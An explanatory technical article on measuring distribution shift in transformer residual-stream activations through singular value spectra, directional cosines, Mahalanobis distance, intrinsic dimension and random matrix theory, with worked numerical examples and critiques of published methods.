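# Spectral signatures of distribution shift in transformer residual streams

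## What is a prompt's spectrum, and what counts as distribution shift?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer assigns each word or word fragment in a prompt (the text a user gives it) a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. The vectors of one prompt point in some directions more than in others. The prompt's spectrum lists how much of their combined size falls along the strongest direction, the next strongest, and so on.

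A spectral signature is a pattern in the spectrum, or in its leading directions, that prompts from a model's training distribution share and other prompts lack. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) found such a pattern in small transformers they trained on synthetic regression problems. Language models tend to make more mistakes on material unlike their training data, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one. The vectors can be measured before the model produces a word, but whether this measurement can serve as a warning for large models depends on what the spectrum measures and on the much less settled question of what "unlike their training data" means.

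### From tokens to a matrix

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, the embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part (often called an MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it to what is already there:

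x_new = x_old + F(x_old),

where F stands for the computation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the starting embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a readout step converts the vector into a prediction of the next token.

The number of coordinates in each vector is the model's width, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Stacking the vectors of one prompt at one layer, one row per token, gives a token matrix. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a prompt of 200 tokens yields a matrix of 200 rows and 4,096 columns after each layer. Hill and colleagues used a much smaller matrix of 41 rows and 256 columns per prompt, taking the vectors just before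 the readout and keeping only the rows for the regression problem's input points. Studies that choose different layers or rows may not be measuring the same thing.

We summarise such a matrix by its spectrum rather than its individual columns because the columns have no special standing in the idealised transformer that Elhage and colleagues analyse. Rotating the whole space, together with every weight matrix that acts on it, would mix the columns but leave the spectrum and the model's behaviour unchanged.

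*mHC* (2025) describes an architecture that gives each token several parallel residual streams with learned mixing between them, so each token has a small matrix instead of a single vector. DeepSeek-V4 has adopted this design, according to *cmHC* (2026). Most interpretability techniques assume one stream, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out, and do not carry over directly. Anyone computing a spectrum for such a model must first decide whether to join the streams, average them or treat each one separately.

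### Singular values and directions

The singular value decomposition finds the strong directions of a matrix. If each row is drawn as an arrow from the origin, the first singular direction is the one that maximizes the sum of the squared lengths of the arrows' shadows on it. The first singular value is the square root of that sum. Each later direction and its value are found the same way, but only among directions at right angles to the earlier ones. In symbols, Z = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are the singular directions, the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values from largest to smallest, and U records how strongly each token contributes to each direction.

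For example, a prompt with three tokens and two coordinates per token might have the rows (3, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1). Two rows lie along the first axis, and their squared lengths add up to 9 + 16 = 25. The third lies along the second axis and has a squared length of 1. The singular values here are the square roots of these totals, 5 and 1. The squares of the singular values always add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries, called its energy, which is 26 in this case. The first direction carries 25/26 of the energy, about 96 percent, so the spectrum is steep. Two rows (3, 0) and (0, 3) would give singular values of 3 and 3, a flat spectrum with no preferred direction.

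A matrix cannot have more non-zero singular values than it has rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The 200-token prompt above has at most 200, even though each of its vectors has 4,096 dimensions.

Many studies instead report the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which describe how the rows vary around their average. Computing them starts with centring, which means subtracting the mean row from every row. For a centred matrix with n rows, the two descriptions agree, because each covariance eigenvalue is a squared singular value divided by n − 1 and the directions are identical. Without centring, the two descriptions generally differ.

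In the three-token case, the mean row is (7/3, 1/3). Subtracting it from each row reduces the singular values from 5 and 1 to about 3.05 and 0.19, raises the first direction's share of the energy from 96 to 99.6 percent, and turns that direction by about 15 degrees. The mean accounted for nearly two thirds of the original energy.

Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, worked out when the mean takes over. Write m for the mean row, and c for the cosine of the angle between m and the first singular direction of the uncentred matrix. Their result amounts to the inequality

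n‖m‖²(1 − c²) ≤ s²_max − s²_min,

where s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest singular values of the centred matrix. The right-hand side measures how lopsided the variation around the mean is. If the mean is long, or the rows are many, the left-hand side can stay below that limit only if c is close to 1 or −1, which forces the first direction to line up with the mean. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) reaches the same conclusion by another route.

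Hill and colleagues describe the singular directions of the token matrix as directions of maximal variance, but the procedure they set out does not centre the matrix first. Strictly, variance is measured around the mean. A leading direction that many prompts share may therefore mostly reflect the average of each prompt's token vectors, not how the tokens within a prompt differ from one another. Either the average or the differences could separate familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones, but these would be different findings about the model.

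### Training distributions and in-context learning

Here, a distribution assigns a probability to every possible prompt. A prompt is in-distribution if drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution if drawn from a different one. Distribution shift is the change from the training distribution to a different one.

The regression experiments use in-context learning, the ability of a model to solve a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word will usually supply the French. In the regression version, the prompt contains 40 pairs of an input x and an output y, followed by a new x, and the model has to predict the missing y. Every prompt has its own hidden weight vector w, with y equal to the product w·x, so w is the task that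 the model must infer. Hill and colleagues specified the distributions of x and w. When they trained a model only on inputs from a 10-dimensional half of a 20-dimensional space, a prompt with inputs from the other half was therefore out-of-distribution by construction.

Their set-up also separates two kinds of shift. The inputs can change while the tasks stay the same, or the tasks can change, because the hidden weight vectors come from a new region, while the inputs look as they did in training. The model never receives the weight vector, so only the outputs in the examples carry information about a new task. Shift can also come from a new combination of known parts. For example, a model that has learned to sort lists of numbers and to reverse lists of words might be asked to sort a list of words, which combines an operation and a type of input that it has only seen separately.

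The wider machine-learning literature makes similar distinctions using different terms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input does not, as when a model trained on photographs is given cartoons. In semantic shift, new classes appear, so a classifier trained to recognise only cats and dogs has no correct label for an aeroplane. This category fits language models loosely, since they are not confined to a fixed set of labels. For language models, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists changes of language, subject domain and task, as well as concept drift, in which the correct answer itself changes. For example, a word that used to signal a hostile review may become slang for praise.

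### Why the term is vague for models trained on the web

None of these definitions helps much without knowledge of the training data, which outsiders lack for most large language models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average was about 41 points out of 100. Training data was among the most opaque subjects, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Disclosure is not much better for models with downloadable weights. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 open-weight releases from 17 model families. None met its criteria for outside access to the data or for train–test overlap, and only three met the criterion for reporting which subject domains the corpus covered.

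Obscure or paywalled text may not be new to a model, either. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, a 2025 study of paywalled O'Reilly books, found that a newer OpenAI model recognised the non-public material markedly better than an older one.

Fourteen of the releases in Islam and Zaman's audit, including those of the OLMo family, are exceptions because they come with training code and enough information to reproduce the data. For these, a researcher can in principle check whether the corpus contained a prompt or something close to it, but has to choose what counts as close.

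Even with full disclosure, the breadth of the web would remain a second difficulty. ImageNet-C, a standard robustness test for vision models, adds blur, noise and similar damage to ordinary photographs. Such damage was new to networks trained on the clean ImageNet collection, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found pictures with the same kinds of damage in LAION-400M, a data set scraped from the web. Newer models may score highly on ImageNet-C because they generalise better, or only because they were trained on similar pictures. To get images that were plausibly new, the team had to invent six highly artificial distortions.

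In work on language models, "out-of-distribution" therefore often means something weaker than it does in the regression experiments. Hill and colleagues extended their analysis to Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, using prompts with Caesar ciphers to decode, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They called a shift of 13 in-distribution and a shift of 4 out-of-distribution, although a shift of 4 also appears in web text, just less often. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) defines the term relative to a set of prompts that the researchers chose, rather than the training data. A passage of 128 words counts as out-of-distribution there because the reference prompts contained passages of 10 to 64 words. Both usages are legitimate, provided that the reader knows which is meant, but success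 at detecting longer passages does not show that a detector can identify material missing from pretraining.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) concede in *At the Edge of Understanding* that a true out-of-distribution set is hard to define for massively pretrained models. One way around this is to train a model on data clean enough to make the boundary clear. They trained a small character-level transformer with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 with essentially no spelling mistakes, so typos are new to that model. They also put typos in 5 percent of the words in exam questions for Llama 3.1 8B, and its accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent. This shows that typos make questions harder for Llama, but it isn't evidence that typos were absent from its training data, since web text is full of them.

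### Unfamiliar, difficult, answered wrongly

That case points to three properties that studies often merge. A prompt is unfamiliar if it is unlikely under the training distribution. It is difficult if the model tends to do badly on prompts of its kind, whether or not they are familiar. It is answered wrongly if this particular output is incorrect. The three often occur together, which makes it easy to substitute one for another, but any of them can occur without the others. A simple sum in an unusual layout may be unfamiliar but easy, and an ambiguous question may be familiar but difficult. In the cipher test, Qwen3-4B decoded 43 percent of the prompts with the common shift and 10 percent of those with the rare one, so it got most of the supposedly in-distribution prompts wrong and some of the others right.

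Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use this distinction to criticise the standard detectors for image classifiers. Some detectors measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose, and others measure how far its internal features lie from those of the training images. Neither measurement establishes whether the image came from a different distribution. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with full confidence if the aeroplane happens to match the few features that distinguish cats from dogs.

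The argument is weaker for language models. A classifier only needs to learn what separates its labels, but a language model learns to predict the text itself, so it probably retains more of what makes a prompt unusual. Still, an unusual pattern of activations, including an unusual spectrum, is only evidence about a prompt's origin.

Difficulty is sometimes used as a stand-in for distribution shift because it is easy to measure. The LAION-C study used it as one of three signs that its images were less familiar to the models than the older ones, but acknowledged that a high score might also reflect good generalisation. Results on one kind of unfamiliar data do not reliably carry over to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from two open families, OLMo2 and OPT, and tracked their performance on several out-of-distribution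 test sets. After they controlled for in-domain performance, improvement on one test set sometimes went with improvement on another and sometimes with decline, depending on the model. These mixed results suggest that "out-of-distribution" is not a single property with a single effect.

These ambiguities also affect AUROC, the usual score for a detector. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two shifted prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two ordinary ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The shifted prompt has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. In one demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then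 showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with those of the cats, and a detector based on distance from the training features reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

AUROC does not depend on how rare the positive cases are. A detector that catches 90 percent of shifted prompts and wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary ones looks strong, but if one prompt in a thousand is shifted, only about one alarm in 56 is correct. Readers also can't tell from an AUROC alone what counted as positive. An AUROC for telling one data set from another measures a different ability than one for telling wrong answers from right ones, even if both scores come from the same spectrum.

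### Other uses of the phrase

Hill and colleagues' spectral signatures each describe a single prompt, but the term has two other meanings in machine learning. Tran, Li and Madry (2018) introduced it in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* for a trace that poisoned training examples leave in a network's learned representations. They apply singular value decomposition to the representations of all the training examples with a given label, then remove the examples that stand out along the leading direction. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compute spectra from a model's weights and use their shape as a fingerprint to trace which models descend from which.

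## How can a shift be measured in residual-stream activations?

An unfamiliar prompt can spread a token matrix's energy over more or fewer directions, put the energy in different directions, or move the token vectors to another part of activation space. Each change needs its own measure, and a prompt can be unusual in one respect and ordinary in the others. In the formulas below, Z is a token matrix with n rows (one per token) and d columns (the model's width), and s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … are its singular values.

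### Shape: how widely the energy spreads

The most direct method is to plot the singular values in order and compare how fast they fall. A spectral gap reduces the plot to one number, the ratio or difference between two neighbouring values. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) divides the largest squared singular value by the second largest. For a pattern of two fixed directions, like the one Hill and colleagues found, the gap between the second and third values matters more.

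Other measures use the whole spectrum. They start by dividing each squared singular value by the total energy:

p_i = s_i² / (s₁² + s₂² + …).

These shares add up to 1, so the formulas for probabilities apply to them. Their entropy is H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, which is 0 if one direction carries all the energy and ln k if k directions share it equally. The effective rank, exp(H), turns the entropy back into a number of directions. The participation ratio is a similar count:

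PR = (Σ s_i²)² / Σ s_i⁴ = 1 / Σ p_i².

Both measures equal 1 when all the variance lies in a single direction, and k when it is spread equally over k directions. Otherwise, the participation ratio is lower, because squaring the shares of variance gives the small ones less weight. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) defines both measures for the covariance of residual-stream vectors.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use a more general formula, the matrix-based entropy:

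S_α = ln(Σ p_i^α) / (1 − α).

The entropy S_α is computed from ZZᵀ, the matrix of dot products between every pair of token vectors, whose non-zero eigenvalues are the squared singular values of Z. As α approaches 1, S_α approaches the ordinary entropy H, so its exponential approaches the effective rank. At α = 2, its exponential is the participation ratio. The effective rank and the participation ratio therefore come from the same formula with different values of α, so agreement between them adds little evidence.

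Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, add a measure of top-heaviness, which they call eigenvalue early enrichment. It compares the energy in the first k directions with what a perfectly flat spectrum would have there, and averages the difference over all k:

EEE = (2/d) Σ_k (p₁ + … + p_k − k/d).

Suppose one prompt has singular values (10, 5, 1, 1) and another has (6, 6, 5.5, 5). Their energies are almost equal, but the first prompt's energy is mostly in one or two directions, while the second's is spread about evenly across all four.

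| Measure | (10, 5, 1, 1) | (6, 6, 5.5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy | 127 | 127.25 |
| Share of the first direction | 79% | 28% |
| Effective rank, from squares | 1.79 | 3.96 |
| Effective rank, from unsquared values | 2.73 | 3.99 |
| Participation ratio | 1.52 | 3.92 |
| Early enrichment (d = 4) | 0.63 | 0.08 |

The table has two rows for effective rank because papers define it differently, so values from different papers can't be compared without checking the formula. Roy and Vetterli, who introduced the term, divided the singular values by their sum. Many later papers normalise the squared singular values, or equivalently the covariance eigenvalues. Squaring exaggerates the differences between values, so it gives a lower effective rank unless all the non-zero values are equal, in which case the two definitions agree. Skean and colleagues state that effective rank never exceeds the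 exponential of their entropy, but under Roy and Vetterli's definition it is never less than that exponential (2.73 against 1.79, for example). *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses "effective rank" for another quantity, a ratio built from two covariance matrices that reduces to the participation ratio when the two are equal.

These numbers can all be computed without reference data, but judging whether a value is unusual requires reference prompts. Those prompts should match the new one in length, since a 30-token prompt cannot have an effective rank above 30. Early enrichment is especially sensitive to length. If a 200-token prompt in a model of width 4,096 spreads its energy evenly over 200 directions, the formula still gives 0.95, close to the maximum, because the other 3,896 directions must be empty.

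Spectra are also comparable only if the rows of their matrices represent the same kind of thing. Skean and colleagues distinguish prompt entropy, computed from the tokens of one prompt, from dataset entropy, computed from one average vector per prompt. Jha and Reagen pool every token in a batch into a single matrix, and take activations from inside the feed-forward part of the layer instead of the residual stream. If 50 prompts had equal energy and each used a single direction orthogonal to all the others, each prompt would have an effective rank of 1, but the pooled batch would have an effective rank of 50.

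Measures of shape ignore several kinds of change altogether. Doubling every vector doubles the singular values but leaves the shares as they were. Rotating all the vectors into a completely different set of directions has no effect either. This also holds for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Jha and Reagen use to compare two spectra:

JS = ½ Σ p_i ln(2p_i / (p_i + r_i)) + ½ Σ r_i ln(2r_i / (p_i + r_i)),

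where p and r are the two lists of shares. It runs from 0 for identical spectra to ln 2, about 0.69, and comes to 0.19 for the two prompts in the table. Two prompts with the same spectrum in perpendicular directions would get 0.

The singular values and singular directions don't capture word order either, because shuffling the rows of Z leaves them all unchanged. Skean and colleagues therefore also report curvature, the average angle between successive steps from one token's vector to the next. They suggest that sharp turns can appear as a skewed spectrum, but shuffling changes the curvature and not the spectrum, so neither determines the other.

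### Directions: where the energy lies

A directional measure needs a reference from the same model and layer. Hill and colleagues pooled the token matrices of 20 prompts and took the singular directions of the result, v₁*, v₂* and so on, as the canonical directions for that distribution. For each new prompt, they compared directions with the same index:

C_i = v_i* · v_i.

Because both vectors have length 1, C_i is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

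Singular directions have no definite sign. If v satisfies the definition, so does −v, and which one is returned depends on the software. According to *σ-PCA* (2023), the decomposition is unique except for these signs when all the singular values differ, but directions that share a singular value can also rotate freely among themselves. Because of the sign ambiguity, two prompts with the same leading direction might score 1 and −1, which average to 0. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, flip one vector where necessary so that the dot product is not negative. Taking absolute values or squares has the same effect. Hill and colleagues' formula for C_i does neither, although they do square the cosines when they relate them to the model's error.

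The order of the singular directions causes a similar problem. Two prompts, A and B, can have vectors that all lie in the plane of the first two coordinate axes. Suppose A has an energy of 25 along the first axis and 16 along the second, while B has 16 and 25. The first singular direction is then the first axis for A and the second axis for B, so C₁ = 0. The second directions are swapped as well, so C₂ = 0. Both index-wise cosines are at their minimum even though the two prompts span the same plane.

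Principal angles avoid this mistake by comparing whole subspaces. Put the first k directions of the prompt side by side as the columns of a matrix V_k, and do the same with the canonical ones to get V_k*. The singular values of V_k*ᵀV_k are the cosines of the k principal angles. In the example with swapped axes, this product is

[0 1; 1 0],

whose singular values are 1 and 1, so both angles are 0. The calculation finds the best-matching pair of lines in the two subspaces first, then the best match among the lines perpendicular to those, and so on. Signs and order no longer matter, but k does: with k = 1, the same two prompts would be 90 degrees apart.

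A third option is the share of the prompt's energy that falls inside the reference subspace:

E_k = ‖ZV_k*‖² / ‖Z‖²,

where ‖·‖² means the sum of squared entries. Some papers report the ratio without squaring, so a ratio of 0.9 may stand for an energy share of 0.81. This measure counts each direction according to its energy, whereas principal angles count all k equally. Take the prompt with singular values (10, 5, 1, 1) and a reference plane that contains its first direction and is perpendicular to the rest. One of the two principal angles is 90 degrees, which looks like a serious mismatch, but 79 percent of the energy still lies inside the plane.

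Chance sets a floor for all of these numbers. Sakuma and Valeau (2026), in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, use the fact that the squared cosine between a fixed direction and a uniformly random one in d dimensions averages 1/d. The typical cosine is therefore about 0.06 at Hill and colleagues' width of 256 and 0.016 at 4,096. Real prompts rarely give cosines that low, partly because many uncentred matrices share an average vector.

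Directional measures miss changes in how energy is distributed among the same directions, and any changes outside the first k directions. The second omission matters because the strongest directions need not be the most important for the output. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, examined eighteen language models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The readout direction of the predicted token lay nearly at right angles to the main axes of variation between prompts. As the prompts became more diverse, differences between groups of prompts became harder to find on the main axes and easier to find relative to the predicted token's direction. Interfering with the remaining low-variance directions still disrupted the models' text. Guda studied variation between prompts, not between the tokens of one prompt, so the result doesn't transfer directly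 to a single token matrix.

### Why a flat spectrum makes directions unstable

Singular directions are only well defined when their singular values differ clearly from the neighbouring ones. The Davis–Kahan theorem makes this precise for symmetric matrices such as M = ZᵀZ, whose eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the squared singular values of Z. In the version proved by Yu and colleagues, a change from M to M̂ turns the direction v_j into v̂_j, with

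sin ∠(v̂_j, v_j) ≤ 2‖M̂ − M‖_op / min(λ_{j−1} − λ_j, λ_j − λ_{j+1}).

The numerator measures the change as the most that M̂ − M can stretch a vector of length 1. The denominator is the smaller of the gaps on either side of λ_j, except that for the first direction only the gap below λ_1 counts. When the gap is small, a small change in the activations can therefore turn the direction a lot.

In the spectrum (10, 5, 1, 1), the first gap is 10² − 5² = 75, and a change of size 1 can turn the first direction by no more than 1.5 degrees. In the spectrum (6, 6, 5.5, 5), the first gap is zero, so the theorem gives no limit. The first two directions are arbitrary perpendicular lines in their plane, and the slightest change can turn them by 45 degrees. The third direction has no exact tie but could still turn by up to 22 degrees.

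A related result, which goes back to Wedin, applies to the token matrix itself. If E is the change in Z, Yu and colleagues' version of it gives

sin ∠(v̂_j, v_j) ≤ 2(2s₁ + ‖E‖_op)‖E‖_op / min(s²_{j−1} − s²_j, s²_j − s²_{j+1}).

Both inequalities set an upper limit on the turn. When the gap is small, a large turn is possible but not certain, because the change may not mix the neighbouring directions.

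Hill and colleagues reported that out-of-distribution prompts had flatter spectra and less consistent leading directions. The theorem gives a reason to expect less consistent directions wherever the spectrum is flatter, so the two findings are not independent evidence of a shift. An unfamiliar prompt might occupy nearly the same subspace as a familiar one and still produce low index-wise cosines because its leading singular values are close together.

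Comparing subspaces helps if the subspace ends at a wide gap. For a group of k directions, the bound depends only on the gaps at the edges of the group, not on those within it. In the spectrum (6, 6, 5.5, 5), the plane of the first two directions is therefore better determined than either direction alone. But the gap below that plane is only 36 − 30.25 = 5.75, so a change of size 1 could tilt it by up to about 29 degrees, compared with 7 degrees for the plane of the first two directions in (10, 5, 1, 1).

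The energy share E_k has an advantage here because it uses the prompt's vectors directly, without first choosing singular directions for them. However, it still depends on the shape of the spectrum. With singular values (6, 6, 5.5, 5), no plane can hold more than 57 percent of the energy, while with (10, 5, 1, 1) the best plane holds 98 percent. Dividing E_k by p₁ + … + p_k, the largest share that any k-dimensional subspace could hold, would remove this ceiling and make prompts with different spectra easier to compare. It is also useful to split the tokens of one prompt into two halves and compare their directions. If the two halves differ as much as two different prompts do, the difference between prompts is little evidence of a difference in their distributions.

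### Position: how far a vector lies from the reference data

The Mahalanobis distance starts from a cloud of reference vectors with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and measures how far a new vector x lies from it:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Writing Σ in terms of its eigenvalues λ_i and directions v_i turns this into a sum:

D²(x) = Σ_i [v_i · (x − μ)]² / λ_i.

Each term in the sum is the squared displacement along one direction, divided by the variance of the reference data in that direction. If the variance is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, moving 5 units adds 0.25 to the sum along the first and 25 along the second. The distance therefore gives the most weight to the directions in which the reference data vary least, so it can be very large even when a shift leaves the leading directions unchanged. Measures of the leading directions ignore these low-variance directions.

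That sensitivity makes the reference data important. At a width of 4,096, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. With 4,096 or fewer reference vectors, at least one eigenvalue is zero and the formula divides by zero. Detectors commonly avoid this by adding a small constant to every eigenvalue or dropping the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. Either method changes the weights of the directions to which the distance is most sensitive, so two detectors that use Mahalanobis distance can behave quite differently.

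The formula also takes a single vector, so each prompt has to be reduced to one, usually the last token's vector or the average over tokens. If the average is used, two prompts with the same average get the same distance, even if their token vectors are spread differently around it. A single mean and covariance also work best when the reference data form one oval cloud. If the data form two separate clusters, such as English prose and Python code, a vector halfway between them can lie very close to the overall mean despite resembling neither.

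Hill and colleagues combined position with direction by applying the same formula to the pair of cosines (C₁, C₂). They fitted a mean and a 2 × 2 covariance matrix to the pairs from familiar prompts, then flagged a new prompt if its squared distance exceeded 5.99, the value that encloses 95 percent of a two-dimensional Gaussian. The covariance matrix is easy to estimate with only two coordinates, but the test has the sign and order problems described above.

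### Intrinsic dimension: counting along curved surfaces

Effective rank counts straight directions. Points spread evenly around a circle have an effective rank of 2, although one number, the angle, is enough to locate each point. Intrinsic dimension is meant to recover that smaller count by using only small neighbourhoods, where a curve is nearly a line and a curved sheet is nearly a plane.

The TwoNN estimator, short for "two nearest neighbours", does this with two distances per point. For point i, let r₁ be the distance to its nearest neighbour, r₂ the distance to its second nearest, and μ_i = r₂/r₁. If the points are spread evenly at that scale in m dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows like r^m. It follows that the chance of μ_i exceeding some value t is t^(−m), and that ln μ_i averages 1/m. The maximum-likelihood estimate for N points is

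m̂ = N / Σ_i ln μ_i.

A point's second-nearest neighbour is typically about 65 percent further away than its nearest in two dimensions, but only about 10 percent further in ten, because volume grows much faster with distance in higher dimensions.

TwoNN needs no reference data, but it needs enough points for a precise estimate. With 200 tokens, the standard error is about 7 percent if all its assumptions hold. Real text breaks some of them. If two tokens have identical vectors, r₁ is zero and the ratio is undefined. Small random variation around a smooth curve can also raise the estimate, because at short distances the points spread out in more dimensions than the curve has.

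The estimate does not measure the position, direction or length of the vectors. It also depends on what the points represent. The token vectors from one prompt form a different cloud from the final-token vectors of many prompts, and the same shift can raise the estimate for one cloud and lower it for the other.

### How much structure does pure noise produce?

A spectrum that falls away from its first value doesn't necessarily contain a signal. Random matrix theory describes the spectrum to expect from noise alone. Suppose the entries of Z are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ², and let q = d/n be the ratio of columns to rows. The true variance is then the same in every direction, so the true spectrum is flat. For large matrices, however, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the non-zero eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix ZᵀZ/n between

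λ₋ = σ²(1 − √q)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √q)²,

with density

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²qλ).

When there are more columns than rows, a fraction 1 − 1/q of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. *Spatio-temporal patterns of diurnal temperature* (2024), which uses the law to separate signal from noise in weather records, states both this result and the requirement that the observations be independent and identically distributed.

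For 200 tokens and a width of 4,096, q is about 20.5. For noise with no preferred direction, about 95 percent of the eigenvalues are then zero and the rest lie between 12.4σ² and 30.5σ², so the largest is about 2.5 times the smallest non-zero one. For Hill and colleagues' matrices of 41 by 256, the factor is about 5.4. Some decline in the plotted spectrum is therefore unavoidable at these sizes, and the baseline depends on prompt length.

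The law also implies that the Mahalanobis distance can overweight some directions. With twice as many reference vectors as dimensions, q is 0.5 and the smallest sample eigenvalues are near 0.09σ², even though the true variance is σ² in every direction. The distance divides squared displacements by these eigenvalues, which overweights them by a factor of more than eleven in the corresponding directions.

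To find out when a real signal would stand out, statisticians use the spiked covariance model, which adds a few strong directions to the noise:

Σ = σ²I + θ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + … + θ_K u_K u_Kᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, each u_i is a signal direction, and θ_i is the extra variance along it. As Sakuma and Valeau summarise the classical results, a signal produces a separate eigenvalue only if

θ > σ²√q.

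Above this threshold, the sample eigenvalue settles near (σ² + θ)(1 + qσ²/θ), which is higher than the true variance σ² + θ. Below it, the eigenvalue merges with the largest noise eigenvalues and gives no information about the signal.

For the 200-token prompt, θ has to exceed about 4.5σ² for a direction to be detectable in the eigenvalues. A direction with θ = 4σ² goes undetected even though it has five times the variance of the noise directions. With θ = 10σ², the expected eigenvalue is 33.5σ², just above the noise edge of 30.5σ². Even then, the measured direction is a poor estimate of the true one. In the same model, the squared cosine between them approaches (1 − qσ⁴/θ²) / (1 + qσ²/θ), which is 0.26 here, or an angle of about 59 degrees.

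Pooling prompts lowers the threshold because it adds rows without adding columns. Sakuma and Valeau note that every spike becomes visible as q approaches zero. Hill and colleagues' pool of 20 prompts has 820 rows, so its threshold is about 0.56σ², compared with 2.5σ² for a single prompt. If the model's assumptions held, a direction with θ = σ² would be visible in the canonical set but not in any individual prompt. Low cosines at the corresponding index would then reflect the small number of tokens rather than an unfamiliar distribution.

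Published formulas for the threshold differ. Ettori and colleagues require θ to exceed σ²(1 + √q), and equate this with a total variance above σ²(1 + √q)². Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved the original theorem in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. It requires the total variance, σ² + θ, to exceed σ²(1 + √q), so θ needs to exceed only σ²√q. Ettori and colleagues confuse the variance in the underlying distribution with the eigenvalue measured from a sample. In the 200-token example, this error would raise the required total variance from 5.5σ² to 30.5σ².

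Ettori and colleagues also give their detector features that measure how far an observed spectrum departs from the law. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∫ f(λ) ln(f(λ)/ρ(λ)) dλ, where f is the observed density of eigenvalues and ρ is the law's density. Another is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the eigenvalues would have to move to match the law. A strong signal puts an eigenvalue outside the noise edges, where ρ is zero, so the exact divergence is infinite, and any finite value depends on how the software smooths or truncates the two densities. The Wasserstein distance stays finite and grows as the stray eigenvalue gets farther from the rest.

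### Tokens are not independent samples

The Marchenko–Pastur law assumes that the rows of Z are independent draws, but in a transformer they are correlated. Neighbouring words share a topic and a sentence, and attention copies information from earlier tokens into later ones. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* estimates such correlations from about 34 million sentences of an artificial grammar by comparing activations a given number of positions apart.

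Ettori and colleagues argue that the law applies to language models because layer normalisation centres and rescales activations, training leaves the dimensions weakly correlated, and the widths are large. These reasons do not show that tokens are independent. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of one token's coordinates, not the average over tokens, and the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families use a variant that only rescales. A non-zero average over tokens can therefore remain, and it acts as an additional spike. Weak correlation between dimensions concerns the columns of Z, but the tokens are its rows. EigenTrack also builds its matrices from a sliding window of consecutive tokens, which are likely to be among the most strongly correlated.

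In *Eigenvalue density of empirical covariance matrix for correlated samples*, Burda, Jurkiewicz and Wacław worked out how such correlation changes the spectrum. They let the correlation between two samples fall off as exp(−t/τ), where t is the number of steps between them and τ sets the range. When q is small enough, the spectrum looks like that of independent samples with q replaced by q·coth(1/τ). At τ = 10, the replacement is about 10q, so ten correlated samples are about as informative as one independent sample. In their example, which used the covariance of 18 Polish stocks, 255 correlated samples gave nearly the same spectrum as a tenth as many independent ones.

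The correction can be large for pooled activations. With a million tokens and a width of 4,096, the law for independent rows gives a top noise edge of 1.13σ². If the correlations have a range of ten tokens, the edge is actually near 1.45σ², and anyone using 1.13σ² as the cutoff would mistake noise eigenvalues between the two values for signal.

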